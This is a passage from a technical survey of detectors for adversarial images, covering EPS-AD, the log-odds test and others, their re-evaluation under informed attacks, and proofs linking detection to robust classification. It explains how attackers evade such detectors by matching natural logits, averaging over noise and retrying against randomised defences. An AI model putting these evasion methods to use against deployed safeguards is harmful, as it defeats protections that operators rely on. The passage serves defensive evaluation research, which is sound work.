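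A diffusion model can help detect these attacks. DIRE, a detector of AI-generated images, measures how closely a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. In the same experiment, it scored between 0.898 and 0.914 on each of the five generative attacks.

Large visible changes gave EPS-AD less trouble. On photographs of faces with adversarial stickers, glasses or masks, its AUROC was between 0.926 and 0.958.

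### Harmless noise and very small perturbations

Most tests of EPS-AD compare adversarial images with clean ones. In *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, Long, Lin and Yang (2024) also included images with random noise of the same strength as the attack. They counted these as normal, arguing that noisy images are common in practice and seldom mislead a classifier. They trained a logistic regression on each detector's scores. One of the attacks, Square, uses only the classifier's outputs and changes square patches of the image. The AUROCs below are for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 8/255 for the L∞ attacks.

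| Attack | EPS | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.664 | 0.894 |
| PGD | 0.819 | 0.995 |
| CW | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| DeepFool | 0.527 | 0.844 |
| Square | 0.503 | 0.800 |
| AutoAttack | 0.960 | 0.996 |

These figures are far below the near-perfect scores in the original experiments, and the harmless noise is probably the main reason. Suppose a detector separates clean images perfectly from altered ones but cannot distinguish random noise from an attack. If half the normal images are noisy, its AUROC will be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With a second classifier, VGG19, EPS scored close to this, at 0.768 on FGSM and 0.762 on PGD.

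DeepFool images seem to fall between the clean and the noisy ones. With VGG19, EPS scored 0.584 when the regression was trained on DeepFool images and 0.416 when it was trained on FGSM images. These scores sum to exactly 1, as they would if the regression had one number per image and reversed its direction. When the regression learned from FGSM, it treated higher numbers as more suspicious, and by that measure DeepFool images looked more natural than the mixture of clean and noisy images.

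Long and colleagues may have tested a simpler score than EPS-AD's, because it is not clear that they used its trained kernel. Even so, their results show an important difference between the two families of detectors. Feature squeezing, which uses the classifier's outputs, did better than EPS on all six attacks with both classifiers. Harmless noise seldom changes those outputs much, but it makes an image less typical of natural photographs. Long and colleagues' own detector, which repeatedly erases the most influential pixels and fills them in again, scored between 0.952 and 0.9999 on CIFAR-10.

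A second re-test found that EPS-AD was less accurate on small perturbations even without harmless noise. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) trained EPS-AD on FGSM alone and tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. Detection accuracy was 100% for FGSM and PGD, including versions that aim for a particular wrong label, and 99.2% for AutoAttack. It was only 76% to 78% for CW and DeepFool, which make smaller perturbations.

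Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.0000 for CW, but their version was probably easier to detect than the original. They describe it as an iterative attack like BIM and ran it for five steps with the same budgets as the other attacks. The original CW attack, like DeepFool, keeps the change as small as possible, which can make it much harder to detect with a density gradient. Detectors based on the classifier's outputs may also have an advantage on such small changes, because noise easily undoes them.

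Results on video games are also weaker. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied EPS-AD to 1,000 altered frames per attack. EPS-AD detected 87% of the FGSM frames in Seaquest, but only 43% and 45% of the frames from two newer attacks in Pong. These rates depend on the threshold, so they are not comparable with AUROCs. They suggest that success on photographs may not carry over to simple computer graphics, where the statistics of fine detail are different.

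### Using EPS to decide how much to purify

EPS can also be useful for purposes other than accepting or rejecting inputs. A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image to drown out any attack, then removes the noise before classification. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much destroys the image's content. In an example from Sun and colleagues, an image of a dog was classified as a frog after the usual 100 steps but kept its correct label after 60.

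Their method, sample-specific noise injection, chooses the number of steps for each image from the length of its EPS. In the main version the number is

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(‖S(x)‖ − μ)/τ)),

where t* is the usual number of steps, μ is the average EPS length of 5,000 natural images, τ controls how sharply the number rises, and b allows it to exceed t* for very suspicious images. An image with an average EPS length gets half the maximum.

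On CIFAR-10, with a standard purifier called DiffPure, this raised accuracy on natural images from 89.7% to 93.3%. Accuracy under an attack on the whole system rose only from 48.0% to 48.6%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 2.0 points on natural images and 3.3 points under attack. The main benefit on CIFAR-10 was therefore that natural images were spared unnecessary noise.

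Sun and colleagues also tried replacing EPS with the length of a single gradient, which improved accuracy on natural images but lowered it under attack. They attribute the drop to the single gradient's sensitivity to the noise level, which supports averaging over several levels. However, this experiment is a less demanding test of a score than detection is, because a moderately wrong score only changes the amount of noise, while a detector with the same error might reject a natural image.

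### Fifty-one simple image features

The near-perfect results on gradient-based attacks do not prove that a detector needs a diffusion model. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates 51 numbers from each image and gives them to a small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters. Nine describe how the image's energy is distributed between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, and two describe edges and texture. The last is a maximum mean discrepancy from a set of natural images.

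When the training and test attacks were the same, the best version detected FGSM, PGD and CW with at least 99.7% accuracy. When they differed, it averaged 95.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994. The most informative features included the share of energy at medium frequencies and the evenness of the spectrum.

Yang and colleagues did not compare FeatureLens with EPS-AD, and the two groups used different images and attack settings, so their figures cannot be used to rank the detectors. But the results show that common attacks change simple image statistics enough for a tiny classifier to detect them. A high AUROC on such attacks is therefore weak evidence for the particular advantages of EPS. A comparison on attacks with small budgets and smooth perturbations would be more informative.

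Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem about why the features separate the two groups. It shows only that a plane can separate an image's features from those of its attacked version, which is true of any two different points. It doesn't show that one boundary works for all images, which a detector needs.

One version of the detector, trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images, had an AUROC of 0.992 but an accuracy of only 86.2%. It still ranked most adversarial images above natural ones, but the threshold it had learned from CW was wrong for DAmageNet. EPS-AD could have the same problem on a new attack, and AUROC would not measure it.

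### Low false alarm rates and processed images

For the easiest attacks, the published AUROCs are high enough to limit how many adversarial images EPS-AD could have missed at a low false alarm rate. The 500 images in each group form 250,000 pairs of one natural and one adversarial image, and an AUROC that rounds to 1.0000 allows at most 12 of those pairs to be in the wrong order. At a threshold that flags no more than five natural images, or 1%, each missed adversarial image accounts for about six wrong pairs. EPS-AD therefore missed at most two of the 500 adversarial images at that threshold.

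This reasoning fails for the harder attacks. The AUROC for PGD at 1/255, 0.964, is too low to guarantee any detections at a 1% false alarm rate. There are also too few natural images to establish very low false alarm rates. A detector that raised no false alarms on 500 natural images could easily have a true rate of 0.5%, or 5,000 false alarms per million images.

Those 500 images also came from the same standard collections as the images used to train the diffusion models and the kernel. Images in ordinary use have often been compressed, resized or sharpened, which changes the fine detail that EPS is most sensitive to. Compression could also weaken an attack by removing some of the perturbation that the detector is meant to detect.

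Researchers who detect AI-generated images have already encountered this problem. In the GenImage test collection, the real pictures are JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs, so a detector can score well just by recognising compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) corrects for this by saving every image as a JPEG of the same quality before testing. One of the methods it examines adds Gaussian noise to an image and measures how much a network's features change, much as detectors of adversarial inputs do.

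The closest test of EPS-AD used reduced ImageNet pictures. At 128 × 128 pixels, it scored 0.999 with 50 noise levels and 0.939 with 100, so detection can still work after resizing if the number of noise levels, T, is suitable. But every picture in that test was the same size, whereas a deployed detector would have to use one threshold for images that had been processed in many different ways.

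## Experiments with attackers who know the test

Fixed attacks leave traces that noise can reveal, because the attacker has no reason to remove them. When attackers who knew the log-odds test made inputs that react to noise as natural inputs do, the test's detection rate eventually fell to zero.

### The original test of the log-odds detector

Roth and colleagues made the first attempt to defeat their own test. They assumed that an attacker who cannot predict the noise would look for images that stay misclassified on average when it is added. They also tried attacking the test statistic directly, but this worked less well.

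| CIFAR-10 classifier | Detection rate, fixed attack | Detection rate, informed attack | False alarm rate in the informed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% | 81.3% | 4.1% |

An attacker who knew about the defence could sometimes evade it in Roth and colleagues' experiments, although they concluded otherwise. The attack fooled the wide ResNet on 97.2% of images and the test missed 28.6%, so between 26% and 29% of the images must have both fooled the network and escaped detection. Correcting the labels raised accuracy under this attack to only 56%, compared with 92.7% under the fixed attack.

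### Noise stability and confidence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why this attack was not stronger. They split the average shift in the log-odds of class z against the predicted class y into two parts:

average shift = E[f_{y,z}(x + η)] + (−f_{y,z}(x)).

The first part is the average log-odds of z against the predicted class under noise, which is high if noise tends to favour z. It measures how unstable the label is. The second part is the predicted class's lead over z without noise, which measures the classifier's confidence. Their sum is the amount of the lead that noise removes on average. The invented images below show how different attacks affect this sum.

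| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead under noise | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, just across the boundary | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial, very high confidence | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Adversarial, very high confidence and more stable | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Adversarial, ordinary in both respects | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

CW looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so its images tend to resemble the second row. PGD keeps raising the loss and produces abnormally high confidence, as in the third row. The informed attack of Roth and colleagues made the images more stable but left their confidence abnormal, as in the fourth row. An image like the one in the last row passes the test and can still be adversarial, because the definition requires only a wrong label and a change within the budget.

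Tramèr and colleagues add that in logistic regression, an input's distance to the boundary determines both its confidence and its stability. Because the model is linear, the average shift is zero for every input, as the Taylor expansion showed. The test's signal therefore depends on standard attacks ending in regions where the log-odds curve, and an attacker who knows the test can look for an image where they don't.

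Hosseini and colleagues repeated the noise-averaging attack on ResNet-56. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the log-odds test detected 48.8% of the images at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 3.6% at 1%. With a standard deviation of 10, it detected 77.6% at a 1% false alarm rate. As with the fixed attack, this last result probably reflects abnormally high confidence.

### Images that pass the log-odds test

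Hosseini and colleagues then made adversarial images whose logits, with and without noise, resembled those of natural images in the wrong class. The perturbations were still limited to 8/255, and the images fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. With both detectors set to flag 5% of natural images, the log-odds test detected at most 2.2% of the adversarial images at any of four noise sizes. The trained neural network that had outperformed it on fixed attacks detected at most 1.6%.

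The cone around the adversarial image also disappeared. Adding noise no longer favoured the true class, which was not the most likely class at any noise size. The cone is therefore a property of the adversarial images that ordinary attacks find, and other adversarial images lack it.

A defender could respond by training the detector on the new images. Hosseini and colleagues first tried this once. They then ran 25 rounds, each time attacking the latest detector and retraining it on 1,000 of the resulting images. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

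| Detector | Images made to resemble natural ones | Images made to pass this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained once | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained over 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The 62.7% shows that the imitation was imperfect, because the retrained detector picked up traces that earlier detectors had missed. But an attacker who knew the retrained detector could remove those traces too. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. They tested only one classifier and one small detector network, so they have not established this for every detector, although 25 rounds of retraining gave the defender a fair chance to adapt.

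Tramèr and colleagues independently reached a similar result using the original code and a wide ResNet, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They first made images whose noise-free logits resembled those of a natural image from another class. The test detected 17% of these with one kind of noise and 10% with ten. Using more kinds of noise weakened the test because keeping false alarms down required more lenient thresholds. Making the logits look ordinary therefore removed most of the signal, even without accounting for noise in the attack. When they also made the images stable under noise, the test detected 0% of them, and every image still fooled the classifier.

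### A detector with two requirements

Yu and colleagues attacked their own detector, which checks both stability under noise and closeness to a decision boundary. They gave the attacker full knowledge of both checks and the larger of their two perturbation budgets, 0.1.

| Data | Detection rate at 20% false alarms (Yu and colleagues) | Detection rate at 10% false alarms (Yu and colleagues) | Detection rate in the re-evaluation (Tramèr and colleagues) |
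|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 49% | 26.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 18.7% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues' figures are the worst cases across their attacks. They are better than those for feature squeezing, which detected almost none of the images from an informed attack on ImageNet, but a 20% false alarm rate is too high for most uses.

Yu and colleagues argued that evading one check makes the other harder to evade. When their PGD-based attack on ImageNet took small steps, the noise check caught 58.5% of the images and the check for closeness to a chosen class caught 20.5%. With larger steps, the rates were 6.6% and 72.4%. This is good evidence of a trade-off for that attack, but it does not show that the requirements of the two checks conflict. Natural images usually pass both, so adversarial images might too.

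At the original perturbation budgets, Tramèr and colleagues created adversarial images that reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0% and the ImageNet classifier's to below 1%, and the detector flagged none of them.

Tramèr and colleagues had suspected a problem with the original attack because two versions that usually perform about equally well had success rates of 8.5% and 32%. The cause was an unusual form of PGD whose steps became tiny when the classifier was confident. The detector used the same form to count the steps to the boundary, which made the count a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues defeated the published detector, but they think it would probably have worked better with standard PGD, which they did not test.

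### What the test of EPS-AD measured

Zhang and colleagues also tested a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker had access to both the classifier and their detector, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. A weight controlled how strongly the attack was optimized to evade the detector.

| Weight on evasion | AUROC of EPS-AD | Share of attacks that fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 96% |
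| 10⁻⁷ | 0.986 | Not given |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.935 | Not given |
| 10⁻³ | 0.928 | Not given |
| 1 | 0.915 | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues take the last row as evidence of robustness. They argue that making an adversarial image more like natural images also makes it less able to fool the classifier.

However, an attacker at that setting would have done better by leaving the images alone. The detector could not tell unaltered natural images from other natural images, so the AUROC would be about 0.5, and the classifier would still get a few of them wrong. The wide ResNet of Roth and colleagues, for example, mislabels 3.8% of natural CIFAR-10 images. The attack therefore caused roughly as many errors as no attack would have, while making the images much easier to detect. This suggests that the attack's search failed, so the AUROC of 0.915 is weak evidence of how well the detector resists a competent attacker.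 One possible reason for the failure is that the iterative attacks in the paper normally take only five steps, and PGD starts from random noise that EPS detects easily.

A better measure is the share of attacked images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector at a stated false alarm rate. AUROC can't provide this, because it also rises when the detector flags images that don't fool the classifier. If the test used 500 adversarial images, as the main experiments did, only 20 of them fooled the classifier at a weight of 1. The detector could have rated all 20 less suspicious than every natural image, and the overall AUROC would still be 0.915 if the AUROC for the other 480 was 0.954.

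Weights between 0 and 1 matter most. When the weight is 0, the detector catches nearly every image, and when it is 1, at most 4% of the images can both fool the classifier and pass the detector. At 10⁻⁵, the AUROC had already fallen to 0.935, which is low enough that the detector could miss every adversarial image at a 5% false-alarm rate. If most of those images still fooled the classifier, the attack may have succeeded often, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

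The same problem affects Perturbation Forgery, the detector trained on artificial perturbations. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.909 against informed attacks on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, but AUROC alone does not measure how many of the images fooled the classifier.

Some newer evaluations more carefully control the balance between the attacker's two aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector. *TriScore* (2026), which tests a detector of unfamiliar inputs, puts both aims on the same scale so that neither dominates. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tries three weights and repeats each attack five times. EPS-AD needs a test of this kind, but no one outside the original group seems to have published one.

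Indirect evidence suggests that EPS-AD may be vulnerable to informed attackers. Diff-PGD, a fixed attack, produces images that EPS-AD usually scores as less suspicious than natural ones, so an attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it. The length of a single density gradient was also unreliable against the informed attacks of Yoon and colleagues. Diffusion purifiers are vulnerable to attacks on the whole system too, so using a diffusion model does not prevent an informed attack. Besides the 48% accuracy for DiffPure, Sun and colleagues report only 37% for another purifier at a budget of 8/255.

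Another reason for caution is that Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen published defences they re-evaluated, even though nearly all had withstood their designers' own informed attacks. EPS-AD could still be harder to evade than the log-odds test, because it examines the pixels and an attacker must keep the image's fine detail looking natural, but how much harder is unknown.

### What evasion costs the attacker

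Defenders can reply that an attacker who also has to evade the detector will need a larger perturbation or succeed less often. This must be true to some extent, because the smallest change that both fools the classifier and passes the detector can't be smaller than the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Yu and colleagues have some evidence that a smaller perturbation budget makes the test substantially harder to evade. When they reduced the budget from 0.1 to 0.03, their worst-case detection rate on ImageNet rose from 26.4% to 41.8%, at a 10% false-alarm rate. But they used an attack that Tramèr and colleagues later improved on, so a better attack might have found images that pass the test at the smaller budget too.

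At a budget of 8/255, having to pass the log-odds test did not noticeably hinder attackers, who fooled the classifier almost every time while also passing the test. It may hinder them at smaller budgets, which neither re-evaluation tried. For EPS-AD, the fooling rate fell from 96% to 4%, but the attack was weak, so the fall is not good evidence that the test makes fooling the classifier much harder.

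### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

The attacks above use the classifier's gradients, which an outsider may not have. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the log-odds test against outsiders who train a substitute model, attack it, and submit the resulting images to the real system. These outsiders had between 1% and 100% of the original training data and could label it by querying the defended classifier.

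The log-odds test raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one strong attack by an average of 19.3 percentage points over an undefended network, and by 31.9 points when the attacker had all the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the average gain was only 2.32 points. The test therefore gives some protection against weaker attackers, but how much depends heavily on the data.

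Mahmood and colleagues suggest that part of the protection comes from rejecting queries. A flagged image gets no class label, so the attacker can't use it to train the substitute model. This would help only if the detector flags many of the attacker's queries without rejecting many natural inputs.

Attackers who use only queries, with no substitute model, may be weaker still. Mahmood and colleagues left them out because even slight randomness in a defence can make such attacks perform poorly. Yu and colleagues tested an attacker who sees only the system's decisions. Their noise check alone was not enough to stop this attacker, but the full detector allowed little progress.

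These failures are weak evidence of security. Tramèr and colleagues make this point about another randomised defence, which had resisted two query-only attacks, because those attacks generally work poorly against randomness. They also note that even the best attacks transferred from a substitute model typically succeed less than half the time, so resisting them is not evidence of high robustness. EPS-AD does not seem to have been tested against query-only attacks.

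### Robustly trained classifiers

Adversarial training could make the log-odds test harder to evade. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work which found it difficult to alter an image so that its logits on a robustly trained classifier match those of an image from another class. They think their own attack would probably fail against a log-odds test built on such a classifier, but leave open whether a better attack exists.

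But adversarial training also flattens the decision boundary, which should weaken the signal the test relies on. Even if fewer adversarial images existed, the test might detect a smaller share of them. Most of the protection would then come from the classifier's own robustness.

The closest evidence comes from Tramèr and colleagues' attack on another detector, which trains a separate network for each class on adversarial images. At a 5% false alarm rate and a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the detector's accuracy from the 30% originally reported to 11%. When the detectors themselves were used as the classifier, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Longer attacks with more restarts lowered these figures by only about one more point. Unusually, this detector kept some real robustness, but even 37% was lower than adversarial training alone achieves.

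Combining defences can also reduce robustness. Tramèr and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with a component added to disrupt the attacker's gradients. Its designers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 0.16%. An evaluation of a combined defence therefore needs to include the robustly trained classifier on its own.

### Secret noise and repeated attempts

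Roth and colleagues emphasise that the defender controls the noise. But keeping the random draws secret did not protect the log-odds test in either re-evaluation. The test averages over many noisy copies of the input, and with 256 copies, two sets of draws give nearly the same average, so the attacker does not need to know the detector's draws.

Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is. ME-Net, a defence that drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image, had 35% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack its designers had used. When they changed the attack to average over the random choices, accuracy fell to 15%. For an adversarially trained version, it fell from 50% to 32%.

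Using fewer copies would make each decision less predictable but also give attackers a reason to try again. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could fool it by submitting one image repeatedly. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 14 independent attempts give a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Using more random samples would fix this but require more computation.

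The same arithmetic applies to the log-odds test, although that experiment did not involve it. In the earlier example, the average over 256 copies has a sampling error of about 0.06. An adversarial image whose true shift is 0.1 above the threshold would pass about 5% of the time, and one 0.5 above would essentially never pass. With only 16 copies, the error would rise to 0.25, and the image 0.5 above the threshold would pass about 2% of the time.

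Retrying helps an attacker with borderline images, and it helps more when the detector uses fewer noisy copies to save computation. A defender can limit the number of attempts, but the defence then depends on that limit.

EPS-AD averages over 20 noise levels on CIFAR-10 but uses only one noisy copy at each, so its classification of a borderline image may also change between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran it with five random seeds and found that its AUROC barely changed. But an AUROC over hundreds of images can stay constant while individual scores change, and an attacker who retries needs only one score below the threshold.

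## Proofs about what any detector can achieve

A proof can cover every altered input within the perturbation budget, whatever the attacker knows, while experiments can only test the attacks that someone has thought of. One such proof shows that detecting all of these inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Another shows that a vote among noisy copies of an input can guarantee detection, but only for fairly small changes and with many false alarms.

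### From a detector to a classifier

In these proofs, a detector is a whole system that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a natural input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within ε. Because it must label x itself, a system that rejects every input is not robust on any of them.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. The classifier cannot reject inputs, but it is robust on at least as large a share of natural inputs as the detector. It labels an input x̂ as follows.

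1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, choose a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust within distance ε of a natural input x, meaning that every input it accepts within that distance gets the correct label. The attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂, and the classifier searches for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂. Every point it searches is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so any accepted input it finds has the correct label. The search always finds one, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

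Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If interference flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is not a valid word. The receiver can also correct a single flip by choosing the nearer valid word, but after two flips the nearer word is the wrong one. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's proof, natural inputs correspond to the valid words and the attacker corresponds to the interference.

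### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector labels an input with the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of that input for another that gets a different label. If it finds one, it rejects the original input.

A natural input x passes this check if the classifier is robust on it. Suppose an altered version x̂, up to ε away, passes too. The classifier then gives a single label throughout the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂, and the correct label throughout the ball of the same radius around x. The midpoint between x and x̂ is in both balls, so the two labels are the same and the classifier labels x̂ correctly. Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint, which always exists under the L∞ and L2 norms but not under some other measures.

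The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on natural inputs as the detector. The detector built from a classifier rejects every natural input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, so its accuracy on natural inputs is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't conflict with high detection rates against fixed attacks, because it applies only to detectors that handle every altered input within ε.

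A detector may also be much faster than the classifier it implies, because the classifier may have to search a ball in thousands of dimensions for an input the detector accepts. That search is generally intractable when the detector is a neural network, so in principle a problem could have a fast robust detector but no fast robust classifier.

Tramèr doubts that this leaves much room for better detectors, because no one knows how to use extra computation to make classifiers much more robust. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, but it does worse on new images, where extra training data seems to help more than extra computation. The classifier in the theorem uses no more data than the detector, so a slow but very robust classifier would still be surprising.

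*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) offers some theoretical evidence on the other side. It constructs a task in which computing after the input arrives provably gives more robustness than any fixed model with the same training budget. But the task is artificial, the proof relies on strong cryptographic assumptions, and each input has many valid answers, unlike in classification. The paper also cites a 2022 evaluation in which no defence that did extra computation at test time improved on fixed ones. Tramèr's doubt still seems reasonable for image classifiers.

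The theorem also requires a true distance metric. It does not cover adversarial stickers whose size is the number of adjacent pixels they change, because this measure violates the triangle inequality used in the proof.

### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published detection results were plausible. The check needs the share of natural inputs on which a detector is robust, which few papers report, but their other figures give a lower bound:

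robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on natural inputs.

This estimate is pessimistic because it can count an input twice, for example when the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it. Tramèr then compared the result with the accuracy of the best known classifiers at half the budget. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier somewhat or far more robust than any then known, but none of the papers mentioned achieving this.

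The table shows the detectors already discussed here and one by Miller and colleagues, which Tramèr uses as an example.

| Detector | Data and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Noise and gradient steps (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | At least 7% | 5% |
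| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |

The log-odds test is one of the two detectors whose results did not exceed the best known classifiers, probably because Roth and colleagues reported results under an informed attack. For their wide ResNet, which mislabels 3.8% of natural images, the formula gives 100 − 4.5 − 28.6 − 3.8 = 63.1% under that attack, close to Tramèr's 66%. Under their fixed attack, it gives 95.1%, which would have implied a major breakthrough.

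This check can identify results that are too good to be true, but a result that passes can still be wrong. Informed attackers later evaded the log-odds test on every image, so its true robust accuracy at 8/255 was close to zero, not 66%. Yu and colleagues' detector exceeded the best known classifier by only two points, and it also failed completely.

Tramèr's audit excluded detectors that reported only an AUROC, because an AUROC gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. EPS-AD's informed test therefore could not have qualified it for the audit.

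### The comparison with today's best classifiers

Classifiers have improved since the audit, but not enough to make the most ambitious detection results plausible. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public ranking based mainly on AutoAttack, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It correctly labels 93.68% of natural images and 73.71% of images under attack at a budget of 8/255.

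That record still stood in 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same model first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at this budget, none newer than 2024. Bunzel reports a top score of 75.28% for MeanSparse, a modified version of the model, but RobustBench lowers that to 73.10% based on a stronger attack.

A detector tested at 8/255 implies a classifier at 4/255, a budget for which RobustBench has no figures. The leading model's accuracy at 4/255 must be between 73.71%, its accuracy at 8/255, and 93.68%, its accuracy on unmodified images, because an attacker with a smaller budget has fewer options but can still leave the image unchanged.

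The log-odds test's 95.1% under a fixed attack is above that range. If the fixed attack had been the worst possible one, this result would imply a classifier more accurate under attack at 4/255 than today's leading classifier is on unaltered images. The test's 63.1% under the informed attack is below the range, so it would not imply an unusually accurate classifier.

The same reasoning applies to the other three CIFAR-10 detectors that Tramèr audited under the L∞ norm. Their results imply accuracies of at least 96% at 2/255, 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255. All three are still higher than today's best model can reach, which is at most 93.68% at 2/255 and 73.71% at the two larger budgets.

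Bunzel finds that robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on natural images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. A detector added to an ordinary classifier lowers natural accuracy only through its false alarms, which were 0.2% for the log-odds test on the wide ResNet. If the detector were truly robust, Tramèr's construction would turn it into a robust classifier with almost no loss of natural accuracy. Such a detector is even less likely because it would also solve this accuracy problem.

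Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near 90%, however large the models and datasets become. They estimate that people would do about as well, because roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer match their original labels. If no classifier can exceed 90% at 8/255, no detector can be robust on more than 90% of images at 16/255.

A detector built from current classifiers would be much weaker. If AutoAttack finds all of the leading model's errors, the converse construction gives a detector that is robust at 16/255 on 73.71% of images. But it would reject at least 20% of natural images, even though the classifier labels those images correctly.

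### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use noisy copies to build a classifier with a proven guarantee. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label. If the true share of copies with that label is p, and p is above one half, then no change with an L2 length below

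R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. This length R is the certified radius. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the ordinary classifier.

The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes. Changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The copies with other labels fall in some region that contains a share 1 − p of the original cloud. The most damaging region is the one that gains the largest share when the cloud moves. It consists of the points where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original, and these are the points farthest in the direction of δ. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. After the move, the winning label's share is

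Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

This is the flip-rate formula again, with 1 − p as the flip rate. For a plain classifier, it only estimates the distance to the nearest error, but for the vote it gives a guaranteed minimum, because a flat boundary is the worst case. In the earlier example with a flip rate of 2.3%, no change shorter than 0.2 can alter the vote.

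Cohen and colleagues also show that the radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed safe if we know only the classifier's vote shares.

The true share p is unknown, so a certificate uses a lower bound estimated from the copies. In the main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong.

An L∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5, that length is 3.48 standard deviations, so the winning label needs a share of Φ(3.48), or about 99.975%, of the noisy copies. Establishing a share that high at the same 0.1% risk requires about 27,600 copies that all get that label. With 100,000 copies, at most 10 may get a different one.

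Less noise would make the task impossible in practice. With σ = 0.1, the attack is 17.4 standard deviations long, so the share of dissenting copies would have to be below about 10⁻⁶⁷. More noise makes the certificate easier to obtain but the image harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image is typically 16 times as long as the attack. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the ordinary classifier on noisy images.

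### Catching attacks by disagreement

The vote can also serve as a detector for a separate, plain classifier. Suppose the vote labels a natural input x correctly, with a certified radius of at least ε. The vote then gives the same label to every altered version of x less than ε away. If one of these versions fools the plain classifier, the two labels must differ, so a system that flags every disagreement will catch it.

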